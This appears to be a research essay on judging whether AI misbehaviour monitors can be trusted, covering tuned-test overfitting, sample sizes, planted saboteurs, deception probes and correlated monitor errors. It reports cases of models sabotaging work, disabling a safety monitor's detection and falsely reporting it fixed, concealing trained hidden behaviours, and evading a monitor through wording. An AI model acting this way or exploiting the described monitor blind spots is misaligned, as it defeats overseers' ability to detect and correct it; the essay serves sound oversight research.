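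Bourget and Mendelovici think that a justification for a belief loses its force when we learn that it would be just as likely to hold if the belief were false. For example, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A, then learns that the teacher gives everyone an A. A heavily tuned monitor's pass is only slightly better evidence than Bob's A, since a reliable monitor is still a little more likely to pass than an unreliable one. On this view, we should judge beliefs with suspicious origins as we judge any others, by asking how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and the strict and lenient rules matter mainly when we have little idea of those probabilities.

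It is less clear whether people can justify abandoning conclusions they reached by their own reasoning. Schoenfield explains in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* why this is hard to fit into standard Bayesian theory. Before take-off, a pilot like Andy can ask how likely she would be to have enough fuel, given a set of gauge readings. The answer doesn't depend on her state of mind during the flight. If she later reads those gauges, reasons correctly and then gets the warning about oxygen, ordinary updating implies that she should keep the confidence that the readings support. Giving up that confidence seems sensible, but it departs from the plan that, before the flight, she expected would give her the most accurate beliefs.

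Distrusting an instrument doesn't cause this conflict, because people already think, before they look at a thermometer, that a broken one's reading means little. A monitor's verdict is the same kind of reading, so ordinary updating is enough to withdraw trust from it. Schoenfield's puzzle matters more for a builder who has personally read the transcripts, is sure they are harmless, and then learns a reason to doubt their own judgement.

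### Labels that track the truth

A builder has a good reply to the charge that tuning only teaches a monitor to pass its test. If the test's labels are correct, tuning the monitor to match them also teaches it to give correct answers.

Defenders of moral beliefs answer the evolutionary argument in much the same way. As Vavova recounts, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that pain really is bad, even though evolution may have caused us to believe so. Evolution could then track moral truth indirectly, by favouring things that accompany it. Sharon Street, who defends the evolutionary argument, replies that this begs the question, because the belief that pain is bad is one of those in doubt. The builder is in a better position because people can often check a label without using the monitor, as Storf and colleagues did when they ran automatic checks on whether an agent's sabotage had worked.

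The builder's reply is correct for the test's own cases. Whether it holds for other cases depends on what the monitor learnt from the test. If the monitor memorised the labels, the reply holds only for the test cases. If the builder only adjusted the alarm threshold, the reply also holds, within a margin of error, for new cases from the same source, but not for other kinds of misbehaviour. For example, the monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code missed most specification gaming. Better labels on the training cases would not have fixed this, because none of those cases involved gaming.

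Suppose every sabotaged transcript in a test contains a helper function the task didn't need, no harmless transcript does, and the tuned monitor looks only for such functions. All the labels are correct, and the monitor makes no mistakes on the test. It will keep working as long as saboteurs add unnecessary functions, but it will miss an agent that hides a backdoor in a function the task requires.

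The reply also fails if the labels are systematically wrong. If 1,000 cases of misbehaviour include 100 subtle backdoors that the labellers mark as harmless, a monitor tuned to match the labels perfectly has a measured miss rate of zero but a true miss rate of 10%. Tuning may even have removed an ability to spot those backdoors, because flagging one lowered the monitor's score.

### When the stakes decide

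People may have reason to worry about a monitor without knowing how to correct for the problem, because knowing that someone tuned it doesn't show which errors the tuning hid. *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, a paper about evolution and morality, argues that we are not in this position with our moral beliefs, since either we have no reason to worry about them or we have one and can correct ourselves. A monitor's users can still act on their worry. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about a suspicious influence on a belief worries people but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that such cases can still give people a practical reason to act.

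With a monitor, the obvious step is to have a person read the transcript. Suppose uncaught misbehaviour costs the company 10,000, and a human review of a transcript costs 10 and always reveals any misbehaviour in time. A review is then worth its cost if the probability of misbehaviour is above 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%.

If the company in the running example takes the monitor's test results at face value, the probability of misbehaviour after an all-clear is about 0.05%. The expected loss from skipping the review is then about 5, so the company should skip it. If the company instead assumes a 50% chance that the monitor misses 60% of misbehaviour, the probability is 0.33% and the expected loss is about 33, so it should review the transcript. After an alarm, the company should review the transcript under either assumption, because the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is about 3,200 under the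 first and about 2,500 under the second.

Reviewing an all-clear is worthwhile if the chance of overfitting is more than about 9%, so the company doesn't have to believe that the chance is 50%. If it is 50%, a review is worthwhile even with imperfect reviewers, as long as they catch at least 30% of the misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

If the stakes were different, the company may not need to settle its doubts about the monitor. The table gives the expected loss from leaving an all-clear unreviewed, which the company can compare with the review cost of 10.

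| Cost of missed misbehaviour | Monitor certainly sound | 50% chance that it is overfitted | Monitor certainly overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 33 | 61 |
| 100,000 | 52 | 334 | 615 |

The doubt about tuning affects the company's decision only when missed misbehaviour costs between about 1,600 and 19,400. At a cost of 1,000, for example, the company should accept all-clears even from a monitor it knows to be overfitted, while at 100,000 it should review them even if the monitor is sound.

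If the company reviewed every transcript, the monitor would add little. Without a monitor, each transcript would have a 1% chance of misbehaviour and an expected loss of 100, so the company would review them all anyway. The monitor would still be useful if there were too few reviewers to read everything. Even after the discount, a flagged transcript is about 76 times as likely to contain misbehaviour as a cleared one, so the reviewers should start with the flagged transcripts.

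The company could save money by finding out which kind of monitor it has. If the monitor is sound, reviewing the all-clears among 100,000 transcripts costs about 970,000 and prevents losses of 500,000, so the company wastes about 470,000. If the monitor is overfitted, the same reviews prevent losses of 6 million and are well worth their cost. If each case is equally likely, the company could justify paying up to about 235,000 to learn for certain which monitor it has before reviewing those transcripts.

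## What counts as independent evidence and how much of it is needed

To tell whether its monitor is sound or overfitted, the company needs independent evidence, meaning evidence that played no part in building the monitor and doesn't share the monitor's likely errors. It can't use the tuned score or the monitor's own verdicts for this.

### Five catches or fifty-nine

Suppose someone collects five new cases of misbehaviour and the monitor catches all of them. A sound monitor that misses 5% of cases would do this about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), while an overfitted one that misses 60% would do it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Catching all five is about 76 times as likely if the monitor is sound, so it raises the chance that the monitor is sound from 50% to about 99%.

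Such a large increase from five cases depends on there being only two kinds of monitor. If the alternative to a sound monitor is one that misses 20% of cases, the same five catches raise the chance that the monitor is sound only to 70%. The cases also have to be independent. Five versions of one backdoor may count as a single case, and with the original two kinds of monitor, one catch raises the chance only to about 70%.

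A long enough run of catches can rule out a high miss rate without any assumptions about the alternatives. A monitor that misses 5% of misbehaviour has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n independent cases in a row, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. So 59 independent catches with no misses show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

| Claim about the miss rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed if the monitor misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
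|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimums, and a good monitor can easily fail a test this small through bad luck. A monitor that truly misses 2% of cases catches all 59 only about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that this monitor misses less than 5%, the tester needs about 230 cases, and the monitor can miss up to six of them. False-alarm rates are much easier to check because harmless cases are plentiful.

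### Tests that the builder can't see

A test stays fresh only while the monitor's builders can't use it, so it helps if outsiders hold the cases. Outsiders may also find mistakes that the builders overlooked. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated an earlier experiment with a probe for deception. The probe's builders had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers who repeated the experiment found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. The likelihood ratio of an all-clear rose from about 0.04 to 0.27, so an all-clear no longer counts as strong evidence that an answer is honest.

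The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates similar software, which marks places on medical scans that a doctor should check for disease. According to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), makers of some of this software must describe in detail the test methods and data they specified in advance. The test data must include enough cases from each important group, such as patients who also have another disease, to estimate the software's performance on that group. The FDA also recommends that makers ask it to review their study plans before they start. Its guidance includes a section on reusing test data.

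Monitors also need to be tested separately on each kind of misbehaviour. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard deception probe on ten datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which pressure led the model to deny facts it knew. A fresh test made up only of games would not have revealed this failure. If misbehaviour comes in five kinds, a tester needs 59 straight catches of each, or 295 in all, to be 95% confident for each kind taken alone that the miss rate is below 5%. To be 95% confident that all five miss rates are below 5%, the tester needs 90 straight catches of each, or 450 in all.

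A builder whose monitor fails will want to improve it and try again. As with the pass-or-fail holdout, the outsiders can reuse their cases if they keep them secret, telling the builder only whether the monitor passed, and raise the standard to allow for repeated attempts. If the builder may make up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, the monitor needs 104 catches in a row instead of 59, and for up to 100 attempts it needs 149. These numbers no longer hold if the builder finds out which cases the monitor missed.

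### Reading transcripts from real use

Even a sequestered test can differ from real use in ways that a random sample of the company's own transcripts can't, at least until its traffic changes. But most of the sample will be harmless. If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, people have to read about 500 to find five cases and about 5,900 to find 59. At the earlier price of 10 per review, this costs about 5,000 for five cases or 59,000 for 59, both well within the 235,000 that the company could justify spending. If only 1 transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, finding 59 cases costs about 5.9 million. The FDA guidance similarly notes that trials in ordinary clinical conditions may need too many patients when a disease is very rare.

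Reviewers can save effort by reading only transcripts the monitor has cleared, since they will presumably check the alarms anyway. If they read 500 of these and find nothing wrong, the chance that the monitor is sound rises from 50% to about 94%, given the two kinds of monitor and the 1% base rate. OpenAI's practice of sending a random 5% of unflagged activity to further review could provide this kind of evidence, if the later reviewers don't miss the same things the probes miss.

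Checking a sample of all-clears also measures the risk after an all-clear directly, without needing the miss rate or the base rate. In the earlier example, the company should skip a review if this risk is below 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that it is, the company would have to check 2,995 all-clears and find no misbehaviour, at a cost of about 30,000. But even a sound monitor would pass this test only about one time in five, because the risk after its all-clears is about 0.05%.

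These sample sizes assume that the readers recognise misbehaviour when they see it. If they notice only 80% of what the monitor missed, the required sample rises from 2,995 to 3,744. If they overlook the same well-hidden backdoors as the monitor, no sample is large enough to reveal them.

### Planted cases

Testers can avoid the long search for misbehaviour by planting it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this to test Anthropic's pre-release audits. These audits judge whole models rather than single transcripts, but the reasoning is the same. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and also included two benign versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return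 empty lists and said the problem was fixed.

An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and got all five right. The researcher put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recorded the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two models. Those models' average scores didn't stand out either, because all five models showed a good deal of milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The agent's scores would have been enough to expose the two saboteurs if they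 had been compared with the ordinary released model, which misbehaved less.

With only five models tested, the audit's error rates are very uncertain. Catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78% (each with 95% confidence). The saboteurs also were not trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would probably catch an overt saboteur, and they suggest testing subtler ones next, including models that can tell when they are being tested.

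*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted many more cases, and harder ones. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country or arguing against AI regulation, and trained further not to admit to it when asked. An automated investigator questioned each model and listed up to ten behaviours it suspected. The list included the right one about 37% of the time when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and over 50% of the time with the best tools, which used another model to produce a wide variety of prompts.

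The investigator did much better when the researchers had planted a behaviour by training the model on documents describing it than when they had used sample conversations. Misbehaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than either kind, so the 37% may not apply to real cases. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 896 runs with each set of tools (16 on each of 56 models) covered only 14 behaviours.

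Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that revealed good evidence on their own often didn't help the investigator. The investigator used some only five to ten times before going back to conversation, and followed false leads from others. A monitor could similarly do well on a fresh test and still be of little use to the people who act on its alarms. Planting cases in the company's real traffic would test the monitor and its reviewers together.

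### When the labels are in doubt

A planted case is useful only if it is an example of what the monitor should catch. Someone can check a backdoor by running the code, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the watched system believed and wanted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack the examples they need of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

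Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learnt to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could have been a plan to conceal something or just a writing habit. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a plan.

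Another problem is that researchers often put models in fictional scenarios that encourage deception, where a model may be following instructions to play a liar. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be sincere both times.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes are false, whatever its intentions, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could read its beliefs from its chain of thought, a method Smith and colleagues accept for current models but not necessarily for later ones.

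Cooney and colleagues took the second approach. They surveyed seven existing families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief. One believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses the feminine forms and gives the reason in its chain of thought, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

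The researchers measured four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 0.5. On models that had only been prompted to lie, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose lies were visible in the chain of thought.

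Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some way of detecting the lie, so every verified example is a lie they can already detect. A monitor's success on such examples is weak evidence that it can catch lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning.

Doubtful labels also weaken the evidence from a long run of catches. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59 supposed lies and 30 of them turn out to be role play, the remaining 29 show only that it misses less than 10% of lies.

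Errors can also enter earlier, when someone filters the test data. Storf and colleagues warn that a filter that removes unconvincing examples of scheming is doing nearly the same job as a monitor. If both rely on the same signs, the filter discards the cases that the monitor would have missed. Suppose a team generates 1,000 acts of sabotage, and neither the filter nor the monitor can recognise 200 of them. The filter removes those, and the monitor catches 760 of the remaining 800. Its measured miss rate is 5%, but it would miss 240 of the original 1,000, or 24%.

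For their synthetic data, Storf and colleagues gave the filter information that the monitor never sees, including the attack the agent was told to carry out. The filter only had to confirm that the attack was there, which is much easier than discovering it. Automatic checks labelled their test cases without using a language model's judgement.

### A second monitor and its shared errors

A company could also buy a second monitor and act on an alarm from either. If both have a miss rate of q and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the same case is

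q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Two monitors that each miss 10% jointly miss 1% if their errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%, so the second monitor removes 45% of the first one's misses instead of 90%. The second monitor also adds false alarms, up to doubling them if both monitors have the same false-alarm rate.

Recent measurements suggest that correlations of this size are common among language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the leading models in the study, errors were about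 as correlated in pairs from different companies as in pairs of Google's Gemini models.

Weaker models were less correlated. Five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, made a panel of ten judges with an average correlation of about 0.21. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for this panel. It measures how precisely the panel's average error rate can be known, and doesn't mean that 3.5 judges could do the panel's work.

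*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 examples, each labelled by 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. "Right" here means agreeing with most of the people, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous examples. But disagreement among the people explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

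It isn't obvious how to choose a second monitor that will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so choosing the two best monitors may be a mistake.

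Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, leaves about 6% undetected. Adding a much weaker monitor instead, one that misses 34% but has a correlation of 0.07 with the first, leaves only about 4.4%. Hossain and colleagues found a roughly similar correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models, which were wrong about 34% of the time as judges. The weaker monitor would probably raise many more false alarms, though, and monitors' misses may not correlate the way judges' errors do.

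Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, look for a way to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They compress two models' answers separately and then together. If two answers compress to 100 bytes each, a combined size of 130 bytes means they share many patterns, while 190 means they share few. The measure is adjusted for how often each character occurs. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance, so the measure could help to shortlist a second monitor but not to prove it independent.

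A more direct check of independence is to run both monitors on the same 100 cases of misbehaviour. If each misses 10, we would expect both to miss about one of the same cases if their errors are independent, and five or six if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The two monitors should also have different training data and labels, since monitors trained on the same ones may learn the same mistakes. A monitor that reads activations and one that reads actions use different information, so there is reason to hope their errors will differ.

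People may be a better second check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Neither figure measures how often a person misses what a model misses, but the hand-read samples could be used to find out.

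### Knowing how the monitor works

Knowing how a monitor reaches its verdicts can give us reason to trust it, just as knowing how mercury responds to heat gives us reason to trust a thermometer. It can also show us where to look for failures. The standard probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested is trained on true statements, such as a sentence about blue whales. The model processes each statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two cases. Training excludes the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

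This suggests that the probe might react to pretending in general, and earlier studies did find that such probes flag harmless fiction and role play. It might also miss a lie that nobody had asked for. Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in how well probes performed, far more than the choice of training statements did.

They therefore wrote 23 pairs of instructions for different kinds of behaviour, such as bluffing or concealment. When they picked the best of the resulting probes for each dataset, the average AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. But they picked the probes and measured their performance on the same data, and they describe the result as a ceiling. A single probe that they chose on separate cases reached only 0.721. The 0.797 figure therefore needs to be tested on new data, even though there is a good explanation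 for it.

Explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, removing the apparent shortcuts that Fomin found barely changed the probe's performance. An explanation of the monitor is most useful when someone uses it to make a prediction and then checks that prediction, for instance that the monitor will miss any backdoor in a function the task requires.

### Combining evidence and recording doubts

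If a fresh test leaves a 10% doubt about the monitor and an explanation of how it works also leaves 10%, the two together leave 1% only if the doubts are independent. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) considers safety software that has been tested without failures and formally proved to meet its specification. The testers might be wrong about what counts as a failure, and the specification might be wrong too. Someone who doubts the specification should also doubt the testers more, so the doubts aren't independent. In one plausible example, the second piece of evidence reduced the doubt to a third of what the first had left.

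They also found that an entirely favourable second leg can lower confidence, though they don't claim to know whether this happens in practice. It could happen with a monitor. Suppose that after a first test there is a 90% chance that the monitor is good, with a true miss rate of 2%. There is an 8% chance that it is bad and the testers took their labels from it, and a 2% chance that it is bad and the labels are sound. The same testers then run another 59 cases, and the monitor catches them all. A good monitor would do this only 30% of the time, while one that supplied its own labels always would. The chance that the monitor is good therefore falls from 90% to about 77%.

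Engineers often set out such reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe or reliable. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter version. The main claim sits at the top of a tree, supported by narrower claims, which are supported by evidence. At each step, the developers check whether the claims below guarantee the one above, and add any missing assumptions. They also search for defeaters, both rebutting and undercutting, and record each one with their answer to it. They answer a defeater either by showing that it isn't a real problem or by changing the system or the argument to deal with it. To help the search, someone can build a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false.

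One measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering is

weight = (P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

where E is the evidence and C the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that would be equally likely either way. With the earlier figures, a pass on a heavily tuned test has a weight of about 0.05 and a pass on an untuned one has 0.8. Five fresh catches have about 0.97, given the two kinds of monitor in the running example. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against exact numbers and prefer rough judgements of high, medium or low.

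An assurance case for the company's monitor might claim that it misses less than 5% of sabotage in use and cite the tuned score as evidence. The developers would record the tuning as an undercutting defeater, and could answer it by showing that the monitor caught all 59 cases in a sequestered test. A reviewer might then object that the 59 cases came from only three scenarios, which the developers could address by testing more varied cases. The reviewer might also object that none of the sabotage came from a system that had chosen to hide it, and nobody may be able to answer that objection yet. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such doubts to remain if the developers have examined them and deliberately decided what to do about them. For example, the company could keep using the monitor but have a person read every change that gives an agent administrator rights.
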